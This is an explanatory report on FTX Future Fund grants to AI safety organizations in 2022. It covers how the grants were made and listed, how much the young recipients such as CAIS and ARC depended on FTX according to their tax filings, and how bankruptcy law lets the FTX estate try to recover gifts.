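# FTX Future Fund grants to new AI safety organizations, and what happened to the money

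## How FTX came to fund AI safety, and how the funding ended

In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried and a few colleagues paid for a burst of grants to nonprofits that work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. They gave the money through the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of his exchange, FTX, and particularly through its Future Fund programme. Some recipients were young safety organizations, nonprofits founded since about 2019 to work mainly on AI risk. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, less than nine months after the Future Fund's launch. By then some grantees had spent their money, some still held it, and others were waiting for payments they never received. The bankrupt companies' new managers, acting for the bankruptcy estate, later tried to recover some of the gifts for FTX's creditors.

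Bankman-Fried began his career as a trader and founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. Such an exchange holds its customers' money and coins while they trade with one another, and earns fees on the trades. FTX was valued at $32 billion at its peak, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal rejected unanimously*. Bankman-Fried also controlled Alameda Research, a hedge fund that traded cryptocurrency for its own profit. He moved FTX customers' deposits to Alameda, which had no right to them, since customers had deposited the money for use on the exchange. The judges who later heard his appeal said he spent customer funds on real estate, political contributions and investments, among other things, the Associated Press reported in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026). That list does not include charity, though the foundation's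 money came from the people who ran these companies.

He was also a prominent donor to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. At 20 he had decided to "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate the proceeds. The EA argument for funding AI safety starts with the number of lives at stake. About eight billion people are alive today, so a project that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Many effective altruists also count the people who would live later, which makes the figure larger. If advanced AI could plausibly cause extinction, and few funders are paying for work to prevent it, a grant to a small research group can look like good value.

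This reasoning is open to dispute, because nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the odds of extinction, and a funder has to rely on judgement about which projects produce one. When a reader asked the Future Fund's staff how they ranked economic growth against AI and biological threats, they answered that they had a firmer interest in neglected extinction-level risks, and that they disagreed among themselves about the order of priority.

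Bankman-Fried's personal reasons are harder to document. He shared worries about powerful AI with Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, who relies on *New York Times* reporting. In a 2026 prison interview, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity at roughly 25 percent (Mint, *Sam Bankman-Fried says AI has 25% chance of destroying humanity*), but that is weak evidence of what motivated him four years earlier. FTX also invested $500 million in Anthropic for a stake of about 13.5 percent. Grigera Naón dates the purchase to late 2021, while Mint dates it to a funding round in April 2022. Because this was an investment rather than a grant, FTX received shares, which its estate sold in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors. A grant leaves the donor with nothing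 to sell, so an estate that wants the money back has to seek it from the grantee.

### The Future Fund and its three channels

The FTX Future Fund (2022) introduced itself at the end of February 2022 on the EA Forum, the EA movement's main discussion site. It planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle distribute up to $1 billion. Its team of four consisted of Nick Beckstead, the chief executive, who had come from Open Philanthropy, a large EA-linked funder now called Coefficient Giving; Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the EA movement; Leopold Aschenbrenner; and Ketan Ramakrishnan. To distribute that much, each of them would have had to place between $25 million and $250 million in a year, which largely explains why they wanted outsiders to make many of the choices. They described 2022 as a year for testing ways of giving that could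 grow very large, and they hoped for projects that might one day spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars annually.

Bankman-Fried supplied most of the foundation's money, and Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made major contributions. All four had made their fortunes at FTX or Alameda, so having several donors did not make the foundation's funding more secure.

From the outside, the foundation's paperwork looked incomplete. Several university grant offices asked in the comments under the announcement for basic details such as its full name and charitable status. One commenter, writing for the University of California, Irvine, had been unable to confirm that the foundation was a tax-exempt charity under US law. In hindsight this looks like a warning sign, though it may have been ordinary disorganization at a new funder that was moving fast.

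The FTX Future Fund distributed money through three channels, which it described in a public update in mid-2022. The most conventional was staff-led grantmaking, in which the team came across a project, thought it was a good idea and funded it. By mid-June the team had made 25 of these grants, worth about $73 million, which was more than half of the roughly $132 million in grants and investments the Fund had reported across all channels. The team had expected that other funders would largely have supported the best of these projects anyway, and said its experience had been pretty consistent with its expectations. The donor's own account therefore suggests that some large staff-led grants went to organizations that could have found funding elsewhere.

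The open call, a public competition, ran for three weeks, from 28 February to 21 March. Founders of new organizations, especially those less than a year old, had to send a one-minute video like those used in applications to Y Combinator, a start-up programme. The team received more than 1,700 applications and funded 69 of them, about 4 percent, for a total of $27 million. It judged that the call had gone somewhat worse than expected and estimated that its staff could produce more than twice as much value per hour with other work. It did not plan another call in the next few months. One reader of the update objected, fairly it seems, that three weeks was hardly enough for a person with a full-time job and no EA contacts to develop a fundable idea, so the results were weak evidence about whether open calls can bring in new people.

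A regrant was a grant that an outside person, called a regrantor, proposed from a budget the Future Fund had given them. The Fund chose the regrantors and allotted each of them between $100,000 and a few million dollars, with more budgets near the bottom of that range than the top. It left them largely to judge whether a project was good. The Fund's team screened their recommendations mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the wider community, and usually reviewed and approved them within 72 hours.

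The Fund paid regrantors for the volume and quality of their grants. Part of that pay depended on whether the Fund later backed the projects their grants had started, and the team could increase a regrantor's budget if it liked their choices. More than 60 other people, the grant recommenders, had no budget but could recommend grants through a shorter form, and the team gave their recommendations some deference. The team assigned people to the different versions of the program partly at random to compare the versions.

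This channel grew from a pilot with 20 regrantors in late February to a programme of more than 100 in early April, and the Fund set aside over $100 million for a trial that was to last until the end of September. By mid-June regrantors had made 168 grants and investments totalling about $31 million, 110 of them below $50,000. Regrants accounted for 60 of the 76 grants and investments that the Fund had by then labelled as AI work. People working on AI therefore usually got FTX money through a regrantor who already knew of their work, and the sum was often small.

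Readers of the update argued over whether the Fund should publish the regrantors' names. Opponents said that applicants would flatter regrantors or tailor proposals to their known tastes, and one recalled a former grantmaker who had left the role partly because of the flattery. The same commenter conceded that secrecy had risks too, such as nepotism and too little accountability, but thought they were smaller. Nobody in this exchange raised the donor's finances, and the review the team described did not cover them either.

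### The collapse

In early November 2022, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, which exposed a shortfall of about $8 billion in customer accounts. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November. In a public statement, they told grantees that they could no longer process grants and had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business that funded them. They also warned that the Fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants. FTX, Alameda and their affiliated companies filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Control of the remaining money then passed from the people who had approved the grants to people who owed their duty to FTX's creditors.

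A Manhattan jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023 on two counts of fraud and five of conspiracy, according to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal*. Three of his closest deputies, including Ellison and Singh, who were both donors to the foundation, had pleaded guilty and helped the prosecution. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion, which matches the losses Kaplan counted of about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders.

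Bankman-Fried appealed, arguing mainly that Kaplan had wrongly excluded evidence that his investments were sound and that everyone would eventually get their money back. On 12 June 2026 the federal appeals court in Manhattan upheld both the conviction and the forfeiture, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's case summary, *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026). The judges relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision which held that a person commits fraud by using a material falsehood to get someone's money, even without intending to leave the victim poorer. In a passage quoted in ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), the court said that FTX's customers were victims as soon as their money moved to Alameda, however sincerely Bankman-Fried believed that he might return it.

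In September 2026, Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to take his case (The Block, *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction*, 2026). He asked it to decide when a trial judge may admit evidence about victims' losses in this type of case, and whether the $11 billion forfeiture violates the constitutional ban on excessive fines. The Court was expected to decide later in the year whether to hear the case. He has also applied for a presidential pardon, and Kaplan has denied his separate request for a new trial. His claim that FTX always had enough assets to repay everyone also matters in civil cases, because a donor's finances on the day of a gift can affect whether a court will undo it.

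### Where the bankruptcy left a grantee

For a grantee in mid-November 2022, two facts mattered most: whether the money had arrived, and whether it had gone out again.

Bankruptcy law can allow an estate to demand the value of a grant even after the recipient has spent it. An organization that had done the work and spent its grant might therefore owe money it had not set aside.

An organization that still held some of its grant could keep spending it, at the risk of having to raise the same amount elsewhere if the FTX estate asked for it back. It could also freeze the money and operate without it while it waited, or offer to return it.

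An organization that had been promised a grant but not paid had nothing for the estate to recover. It faced a more immediate problem, because it might already have hired people or turned down other donors, expecting money that was now unlikely to come.

Many grants could be in more than one of these positions at once, because a funder may pay in instalments. Suppose the Future Fund had promised an organization $600,000 over two years and paid half of it in May 2022, and the organization had spent $100,000 by November. It would have $200,000 left in the bank and would probably never receive the other $300,000. The estate could ask for the return of at most the $300,000 already paid. The gap in the organization's budget could reach $500,000 if it decided not to touch the money in the bank. A public list of grants would show a single entry for $600,000.

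## What the donor's published lists show

The Future Fund's mid-2022 update gave totals by subject for everything the Fund had awarded up to the middle of June. Its website named recipients on two pages, a grants page for open-call and staff-led awards and a regrants page for awards that regrantors had proposed. The totals are the better guide to how much went to AI, because the two pages omitted more than half of the awards. But only the pages gave much detail about which organizations got the money and what it was for.

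### How much went to AI

*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reports 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for artificial intelligence worth about $20 million. AI had more awards than any other subject but came third in money, behind effective altruism ($34 million) and biological risk ($30 million). The average AI award was about $260,000, while the average award in other subjects was roughly $600,000.

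| Channel | AI awards | AI money | All awards | All money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrants | 60 | $11 million | 168 | $31 million |
| Open call | 15 | $5 million | 69 | $27 million |
| Staff-led | 1 | $5 million | 25 | $73 million |
| Total | 76 | $20 million | 262 | $132 million |

Subtracting the regrants and the open call from the AI total leaves a single staff-led award of about $4 million. The Fund's breakdown lists it as $5 million because of rounding. About 7 percent of all staff-led money went to work the team labelled as AI.

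A $5 million regrant to Ought, a nonprofit that was building a research assistant called Elicit on top of a language model, dominates the regrant figure. The Fund argued that Elicit would contribute to research on supervising AI by its process, in which people check the steps a system takes as well as its final answer. The update does not list Ought's subject heading, but it was almost certainly AI, because the other natural heading, "Epistemic Institutions", had only $4 million in regrants altogether.

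Ought and the one staff-led award account for about half of the AI money, and the other 74 awards shared about $10 million. Without Ought, the average AI regrant was about $100,000. Many were much smaller, since regrantors also made more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 to university students for summer research and study, mostly in AI safety.

The open call's AI money went mainly to universities. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, got the largest award, $1.5 million for theoretical work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its designers intend. At the University of California, Berkeley, Anca Dragan got $800,000 and Sergey Levine got $600,000. Three smaller awards to researchers at Cambridge, Utah and Columbia brought the academic total to about $3.7 million of the roughly $5 million.

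Beckstead and colleagues had hoped the open call would attract founders from neighbouring fields, such as technology entrepreneurs who had read about existential risk, to launch new projects. They wrote that they "didn't really get much of that". Most of the applications that interested them came from people who already worked in the Fund's areas or belonged to the EA community.

The $20 million also leaves out some money that many people would count as support for AI safety. Lightcone Infrastructure received a staff-led grant of $2 million. It runs LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. The only staff-led AI award was worth about $5 million, so the Fund must have put Lightcone's grant under another heading, most likely effective altruism.

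By September 2022 the Fund's stated commitments had passed $160 million, at least $28 million more than in June. Most of the increase may have come from about $25 million in grants that, according to the June update, the team was likely to award soon. If AI kept its 15 percent share, its total would have reached about $24 million by September. This projection is rough because a single large grant could have changed the share substantially.

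### The organizations on the lists

In late July 2022 the two web pages together listed 112 entries worth about $91 million. About $19 million of that was investments, mostly in biotechnology companies. The Fund had made 262 awards worth $132 million by mid-June, so at least 150 awards and $41 million were missing from the pages. The pages were least complete for regrants, listing only 46 when regrantors had already made 168.

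Going by their descriptions, 20 of the 46 regrants were for AI, worth about $7.5 million in total. Only four of these went to organizations for their own work: Ought, AI Impacts, Apart Research and the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli group. Seven supported individual researchers or students, typically for a few months, and five paid for prizes or competitions. The rest included two training programmes, a policy retreat and a team building a model of AI risk.

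The table below combines those four with the main safety-related organizations on the grants page. The founding years are approximate because the Fund's pages did not list them. "New" marks the young safety organizations.

| Recipient | Founded | Amount | Channel | Purpose | Type of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apart Research | 2022 (new) | $95,000 | Regrant | Create the organization and a platform for sharing AI safety research ideas | Founding |
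| ALTER | 2021 or 2022 (new) | $320,000 | Probably open call | Conferences and grants to bring academics into AI safety; policy work on biological risk | General |
| ALTER | as above | $200,000 | Regrant | Salary for one mathematics researcher for 1.5 to 3 years | Project |
| AI Safety Support | 2020 (new) | $200,000 | Probably open call | Coaching, events and training for AI safety researchers | General |
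| Legal Priorities Project | 2020 | $700,000 | Open call or staff-led | One year of salaries and running costs | General |
| Legal Priorities Project | as above | $480,000 | Open call or staff-led | Two new hires and a summer institute for law students from outside the US | Expansion |
| AI Safety Camp | 2018 | $290,000 | Probably open call | Part of two directors' salaries and the costs of a physical camp | General |
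| AI Impacts | 2014 | $250,000 | Regrant | Repeat a 2016 survey of AI researchers | Project |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 2021, from an older team | $2 million | Staff-led | LessWrong, conferences and an office | General |
| Ought | 2017 or 2018 | $5 million | Regrant | Build Elicit | Project |

The channels listed in the table for AI Safety Camp, AI Safety Support and ALTER are inferences. The Fund's staff had made only one AI award of their own, and it was far larger than any of these three grants. If the Fund counted the three grants as AI and made them by mid-June, they came through the open call. The inference is least certain for ALTER, which also worked on biological risk, so the Fund may not have counted its grant as AI.

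Two of the organizations are hard to classify. The Legal Priorities Project was young, but it did legal research on the long-term future in general, so AI was only part of its work. Lightcone took its name in 2021, but its team had already been running LessWrong for several years.

The three organizations that clearly count as new received a total of $815,000, less than a tenth of the $9.5 million in the table. Ought and Lightcone received nearly three quarters of the table's total. A looser definition that adds the Legal Priorities Project and two young groups with wider remits, Nonlinear ($250,000) and EffiSciences ($135,000), raises the amount for new organizations to only about $2.4 million.

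Apart Research is the only organization in the table whose grant paid for its founding. The Fund described an organization that would run a platform for research ideas and teaching materials, introduce AI safety researchers to one another and recruit newcomers. Another regrant gave one person $50,000 for six months of AI safety research. At that rate, Apart's $95,000 would have supported only one researcher for a little under a year.

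The Fund was willing to spend much more to start an organization in another field. A $2 million regrant funded the creation of the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, including salaries for a director and a team of forecasters. That was 21 times what Apart, an equally new organization, received.

In describing its regranting programme, the Future Fund listed incubating new projects first among the grants it wanted, especially projects that could eventually "scale up dramatically". A founder with a small regrant therefore had some reason to hope for a larger award later, and the collapse ended that possibility too. The lists don't include these possible later awards, so they probably understate what the newest organizations lost.

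The other new organizations faced different risks if their grant money did not arrive. AI Safety Support received general funding, which normally covers salaries and other running costs, so a missing payment could have strained the whole organization. ALTER's regrant covered one researcher's salary, so losing it would have threatened one position. How heavily either group relied on FTX depends on its other income, so it cannot be judged from the grant amounts alone.

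### What is missing from the lists

The 112 entries do not include two young safety organizations that received large sums from FTX. The first is the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit founded in 2022. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023), FTX told the bankruptcy court in a motion for a subpoena that it had transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS in 2022. The motion was an early step in a dispute that the court record covers in more detail.

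The second is the Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded in 2021. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC said that it had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier that year and intended to return the money.

CAIS and ARC together received at least $7.75 million, more than nine times the $815,000 that the lists show for new safety organizations. With CAIS and ARC included, new organizations received about as much as Ought and Lightcone combined. Because the lists omit them, a reader who relied on the lists alone would wrongly conclude that FTX gave new AI safety groups a modest amount of seed money and kept its large grants for older ones.

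Some of CAIS's money could be on the lists under other names, because several entries name a contest or course without naming the organization that ran it. The AI competitions and training programmes on the regrants page with no named host total $920,000, so even if all of that went to CAIS, more than $5.5 million would still be missing from the lists.

The Fund did not hide that the lists were partial. It presented them as a wide selection of its awards, and Beckstead and colleagues referred readers to the two pages for "all of our public grants and investments so far", which implies that others were not public. The smallest entry on the regrants page was $25,000, so the page did not name the students who received between $3,000 and $20,000. It seems reasonable, and perhaps considerate, to leave out a student's summer stipend.

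No entry on the grants page matches the staff-led AI award of about $5 million, which is a stranger omission because it was one of the Fund's two largest AI awards. The only $5 million entry there is for the Atlas Fellowship, which gave scholarships to high school students. The June update does not name the AI award's recipient either, although its examples of large staff-led grants include Lightcone's $2 million.

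CAIS is a natural guess for the recipient of the $5 million award, but the amounts don't match cleanly. The $6.5 million covers payments over all of 2022, and the $5 million is a rounded figure for one award made by mid-June. The recipient could have been someone else.

These gaps make it hard to produce a single total for AI. The $7.75 million for CAIS and ARC can be added to the Fund's $20 million only if none of it was already counted there. The June totals include awards that the Fund did not name, so they may contain some or all of the money for CAIS. It is also unclear whether they include ARC's grant, because ARC attributes it to the FTX Foundation, and the June update did not cover the Foundation's activities outside the Future Fund.

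The June total and the grants to these two organizations add up to between about $20 million, if the total already included both, and about $28 million, if it included neither. Other awards from the summer and autumn would raise both figures, as would any further grants the Foundation made outside the Future Fund.

### Awards and payments

The lists show the amounts awarded, which may differ from the amounts paid. Most entries on the grants page began "We recommended a grant". After a recommendation, somebody still had to draw up an agreement and send the money, and neither page recorded whether that had happened. The team warned in November about unpaid grants, so some of the listed grants were almost certainly never paid in full.

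Some of the listed amounts were upper limits. Beckstead and colleagues described the AI Impacts grant as "up to $250k" and the grant for ML Safety Scholars, a nine-week summer course, as "up to $490k". The regrants page listed both amounts without "up to". If AI Impacts had run its survey for less, the Fund might have paid less, but the entry would still have shown the full amount.

Several awards were meant to last more than a year. ALTER's researcher was to receive a salary for one and a half to three years, and a doctoral student at Columbia was awarded $100,000 for research assistants over three years. The lists do not show whether the Fund paid such grants up front or in instalments.

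The lists also don't always name the organization that handled the money. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university researchers, was to administer a $155,000 grant for a machine-learning competition, but the entry is under the competition's name. The Legal Priorities Project received two grants of its own and also administered a $137,500 essay contest. If the prize money passed through its accounts, they would show about $1.3 million from FTX rather than the $1.18 million in the table.

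The pages also changed over time. In a comment under the Future Fund's launch announcement, a reader pointed out that a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, was on the grants page on 31 August 2022 but had since disappeared. The Fund might have cancelled the grant, changed it, or only edited the page. Saved versions from different months can therefore give different totals, and if a grant is missing from one version, that is weak evidence that the Fund never made it. CAIS or ARC may have appeared on a later version than the one from July.

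The same reader found that a grant to Michael Robkin, who was developing protective equipment, did not appear when visitors filtered the page by open call or by staff-led grants. Beckstead and colleagues had discussed his project among the results of the open call, so the page was probably missing a label. This small error would have made the totals too low for anyone who used the filters to add up the grants in each channel.

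### Two errors in copies of the lists

The Fund's website later went offline, and people now often work from copies. The Fund gave $250,000 through the open call to Apollo Academic Surveys, which collects and publishes the opinions of academic experts in many fields. Readers may confuse this grantee with Apollo Research, an AI safety organization that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo Research was founded in 2023, after the Future Fund had ceased to exist, so it cannot have been a grantee.

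The other mistake is to read the dates in a spreadsheet copy of the lists as award dates. The spreadsheet dates all 112 entries 27 July 2022, which is probably the day somebody copied the web pages. That cannot be the date of every award, because Ought's $5 million and Levine's $1.5 million were already in the update the Fund's team posted at the start of July. The difference matters because the time between a payment and a bankruptcy filing can affect whether the estate may recover the money. The spreadsheet's date would put every award less than four months before FTX filed, but some were several months older.

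## What tax filings show about dependence on FTX

To judge how much an organization relied on FTX, one has to compare its grant with the rest of its money, because $1 million could be a tenth of one organization's income and nearly all of another's. For US nonprofits, the main public source is Form 990, a yearly tax return that shows income, spending, assets and debts. Organizations report these figures themselves, and an outside auditor may never have checked them.

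An organization's FTX share is the FTX-linked money it received in a year divided by its total income that year. Form 990 shows the total income but usually not the FTX money, because the public copy normally leaves out donors' names. The FTX figure has to come from the donor, the recipient or the bankruptcy estate. Both figures are public for two young safety organizations, CAIS and ARC.

### The Center for AI Safety

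CAIS started in April 2022 and reported a total income of $6,660,060 for the year. Intellispect, which reproduces nonprofits' tax returns line by line, and Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, a summary of the group's finances, both give this total. Both took it from the same return, so a copying error is unlikely, but CAIS could have made a mistake in the return itself.

FTX's subpoena motion, as Bloomberg Law reported, put its transfers to CAIS in 2022 at $6.5 million or more. The calculation is short:

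$6,500,000 ÷ $6,660,060 = 97.6 percent

Because FTX gave its figure as a minimum, the true share could be higher still. Everyone else together supplied at most about $160,000.

This calculation assumes that all the FTX money went to the legal entity that filed the return. The Future Fund opened more than a month before CAIS existed, so some early money might have gone through another charity first. If so, another donor must have supplied a large part of the $6.66 million. The obvious candidate is Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, but Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists its grants to CAIS of $5.16 million and $4.03 million under 2023. The simplest explanation is that nearly all of CAIS's 2022 income came from FTX.

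CAIS had plenty of cash when FTX collapsed, even though 98 percent of its 2022 income came from FTX. It spent only $816,760 that year, or about $91,000 a month if its spending began in April. At the end of December it had $5.9 million in the bank, enough for 65 months at that rate. Its income from other sources that year would have covered less than two months.

At the end of 2022, CAIS's assets exceeded its debts by $5.84 million. If it had been obliged to repay the full $6.5 million then, it would have been about $657,000 short. CAIS could have had more than five years of funding or been insolvent, depending on whether the FTX estate could make it repay.

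The 65-month figure is also too high as a forecast, because early-stage organizations usually plan to hire. In 2022, CAIS had five employees and described itself as being in its "early developmental stages". It had run a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and a competition to detect hidden malicious behaviour in AI models, and it had just launched a fellowship for philosophers. If its monthly spending had quadrupled, its cash would have lasted about 16 months.

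CAIS also appears to have had little freedom in how it used the money. On its return, it classed $5,841,740 of its net assets as subject to donors' restrictions, which limit what a gift can be spent on or when, and $1,560 as unrestricted. The restricted amount is exactly the year's donations minus the year's spending, so CAIS apparently treated every donated dollar as restricted. Some of the restrictions may only have set aside money for later years, which would fit a large grant to an organization that was just beginning to spend.

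CAIS recorded no liability for money it might owe the FTX estate. Its only debts were about $100,000 in ordinary bills and accrued expenses. The IRS received the return on 15 November 2023, three weeks after FTX filed the subpoena motion, so CAIS probably knew of the estate's interest by then. But US accounting rules generally require an organization to record a possible loss only when it is probable and the organization can reasonably estimate the amount. The lack of a recorded liability is therefore weak evidence about whether CAIS would have to repay anything.

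### The Alignment Research Center

ARC reported $4,466,022 in income and $1,425,170 in spending for 2022, according to Intellispect. Its $1.25 million FTX grant equals 28 percent of the reported income. The grant's actual share may be lower, because ARC may have left it out of that figure.

In its tax filing, ARC listed $1,250,000 under "other liabilities" at the end of 2022. It did not name the creditor, but the amount matches the FTX grant it had said it would return. Open Philanthropy awarded ARC the same amount in November 2022, but ARC had no reason to list a grant as a liability if it meant to keep the money. The liability is therefore almost certainly the FTX grant.

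An organization that records a debt like this has to balance it with another entry. ARC could have subtracted the grant from its income, counted the repayment as an expense or adjusted its net assets directly. It evidently did not count the repayment as an expense, because its total spending exceeded the debt by only $175,000, which would not have covered its $671,392 in salaries. If ARC subtracted the grant from its income, the $4.47 million excludes FTX money, so total receipts were about $5.72 million and the FTX share was 22 percent. If it adjusted its net assets instead, the $4.47 million includes the grant and the share was 28 percent.

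ARC could have paid for all of its 2022 work without FTX. Other donors gave it at least $3.2 million, more than twice what it spent that year, and this matters more than the choice between 22 and 28 percent. CAIS spent much less than ARC, but its other income would have covered only about a fifth of its spending.

ARC then grew quickly. Cause IQ's *Alignment Research Center* lists income of $10.0 million and spending of $6.3 million for 2023, and ARC's staff rose from 8 to 28. Giving back the $1.25 million became a smaller sacrifice as ARC grew, because that sum would have paid for ten and a half months of work at the 2022 rate of spending but less than two and a half months at the 2023 rate.

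The 2023 accounts also suggest that the debt to FTX was gone by the end of that year. ARC began 2023 with net assets of $3.36 million and took in $3.77 million more than it spent, so it should have ended the year with net assets of about $7.13 million. Its total assets were $7.41 million, so its debts of all kinds should have come to only about $280,000. ARC announced the repayment in a 2024 update, so it may have paid in 2023 and reported it later. An accounting adjustment outside income and spending could also explain why the accounts and the announcement seem to point to different dates.

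### How timing distorts the share

An organization's reported income is often uneven from year to year. Suppose a donor promises an organization $3 million for three years' work, and other donors give it $1 million each year. Under US accounting rules, the organization generally counts the whole promise as income in the first year, unless the donor has attached conditions to it. The donor's share of income is then 75 percent in the first year and zero in the next two, even though its money covers half the budget each year.

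Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit about as old as ARC, shows how far income and spending can diverge. The amounts below come from ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, which compiles the organization's tax returns.

| Year | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.90 million | $2.34 million |
| 2022 | $12.05 million | $12.76 million |
| 2023 | $10.04 million | $12.59 million |
| 2024 | $0.02 million | $2.92 million |

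In 2024 Redwood funded almost all its work from savings. A $1 million gift from one donor that year would have made up about 98 percent of its income, the same as FTX's share at CAIS. But the gift would have paid for only four months of work, and Redwood already had enough net assets to last about two years.

Redwood is not on the Future Fund's public lists, but those lists were incomplete, so it may still have taken FTX money. If it took none, it would make a useful comparison. Its accounts show that a new safety group could raise more than $10 million a year while FTX was not publicly listed as a donor.

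A large unexplained debt in a tax filing does not prove that an organization planned to repay FTX. Intellispect lists $3.12 million in "other liabilities" for Redwood at the end of 2022. Redwood already had almost $3 million in total liabilities a year earlier, before FTX failed, so most of the 2022 amount probably has another cause. ARC's debt is easier to interpret because ARC publicly stated the amount and what it was for.

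FTX's share of each organization's income is much lower when measured over two years instead of one. Grantable lists about $10.7 million in grants to CAIS for 2023. Adding this to CAIS's 2022 income puts FTX's share over the two years below 40 percent. The same calculation for ARC gives 8 or 9 percent. These averages may understate how much the organizations relied on FTX when it collapsed, since some later donors may have given because the FTX money was gone or at risk.

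Unpaid promises distort the share in the opposite direction. If FTX promised an organization $500,000 and never paid, the organization's FTX share is zero. But it may have hired people counting on the money, and it could have been worse off than a group with a high share and cash in the bank. CAIS had received the income reported on its return. It listed no unpaid pledges at the end of 2022, and its cash balance matches its reported income minus its spending, adjusted for small changes in bills and prepayments.

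### Organizations inside a fiscal sponsor

Many young projects have no tax return because they are not separate legal entities. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives and holds money for such a project, usually for a fee, so the project can accept charitable grants before setting up its own charity. The sponsor files one return for everything it runs, which may show its total income but not how much belonged to any one project.

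In 2022, Lightcone Infrastructure was a project of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that also runs workshops on reasoning. CFAR's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* lists $11.65 million in income and $10.16 million in spending for that year. About $9.0 million of the spending appears to fall under research activities, most of which CFAR carried out under the Lightcone name. CFAR did not divide its income by activity.

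If all of Lightcone's $2 million award arrived in 2022, it made up 17 percent of CFAR's income. The award must have been a larger share of Lightcone's income, unless CFAR had no income outside the project, but CFAR's return does not show how much larger. The $2 million would have covered about 22 percent of the research spending. Any FTX money beyond the listed award would raise both percentages.

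These fairly low percentages don't necessarily mean that CFAR was in a comfortable position, because they don't reflect its debts. Those rose from $1.2 million to $21.4 million in 2022, the year CFAR bought the Rose Garden Inn to expand its research centre. An organization with large debts may struggle to absorb even a modest loss of income.

| Organization | Started | 2022 income | FTX money | FTX share |
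|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS | 2022 | $6.66 million | At least $6.5 million, paid | About 98% or more |
| ARC | 2021 | $4.47 million, perhaps without the FTX grant | $1.25 million, paid | 22% or 28% |
| CFAR, including Lightcone | 2011 | $11.65 million | $2 million, awarded | 17% if FTX paid it all in 2022 |

Ought, an older group with a $5 million regrant, would be another natural comparison. But the Future Fund's lists don't include Ought's total income for 2022 or how much of the grant it received that year, so they aren't enough to calculate the grant's share of its income.

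The lists also lack this information for Apart Research, ALTER and AI Safety Support, three young safety organizations. ALTER is Israeli, and a foreign charity would not normally report its accounts on a US Form 990. Small size is less likely to explain why a US group has no public accounts. According to ProPublica, groups with less than $200,000 in income and less than $500,000 in assets can file a shorter form, which still gives their total income, and only those with less than $50,000 in income can avoid both forms. Apart's $95,000 grant alone would have put a US nonprofit above the $50,000 limit.

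CAIS and ARC are thus the only two of the five young safety organizations known to have received FTX awards for which the share of funding from FTX is available. Counting the Legal Priorities Project, Nonlinear and EffiSciences would make it two of eight. CAIS and ARC account for about 90 percent of the known total awarded to the five, so their accounts show where most of that money went. They reveal little about how much a typical small recipient depended on FTX.

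The smallest groups may have relied on FTX as heavily as CAIS did. Apart's grant was meant to create the organization, and a new group's first donor often supplies nearly all of its early income. A high FTX share of a group's first-year income is therefore poor evidence that nobody else would have funded it.

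## When a bankrupt donor's gifts can be taken back

A bankrupt company usually owes more than it can pay, so money it gave away shortly before bankruptcy might otherwise have gone to its creditors. US law therefore lets the bankruptcy estate undo some earlier payments, even if the recipient did nothing wrong.

The Bankruptcy Code gives the power to take back gifts to a "trustee". In a Chapter 11 reorganization, the type of bankruptcy FTX filed for, the company's management normally exercises the trustee's powers, so FTX's new managers could sue on behalf of the estate. They would have to ask the court to "avoid" a payment, which means legally cancelling it, and to order someone to hand over the money. This may not be the original recipient, who may have passed the money on.

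### Fraudulent transfers

The main law a bankrupt donor's estate can use to take back a gift is section 548 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code (Title 11), which covers "fraudulent transfers". The estate can use it in either of two ways.

One way for the estate to take back a gift is to prove that the company made it with actual intent "to hinder, delay, or defraud" someone it owed, or would later owe, money. Only the donor's intent counts, so an honest charity can lose. The estate doesn't have to show that the company was insolvent. Bankman-Fried's conviction for defrauding customers, investors and lenders would help the estate, but it wouldn't settle the matter, because prosecutors didn't have to prove that he made any particular grant in order to cheat someone.

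The other way, often called constructive fraud, requires no bad intent. The estate has to show that the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value" for its money. It also has to show that the company was insolvent or became so because of the payment, had unreasonably little capital for its business, or expected to take on debts it couldn't pay. If FTX always had enough assets, as Bankman-Fried claims, the estate would lose insolvency, its simplest argument for constructive fraud, but the shortfall in customer accounts makes his claim hard to believe.

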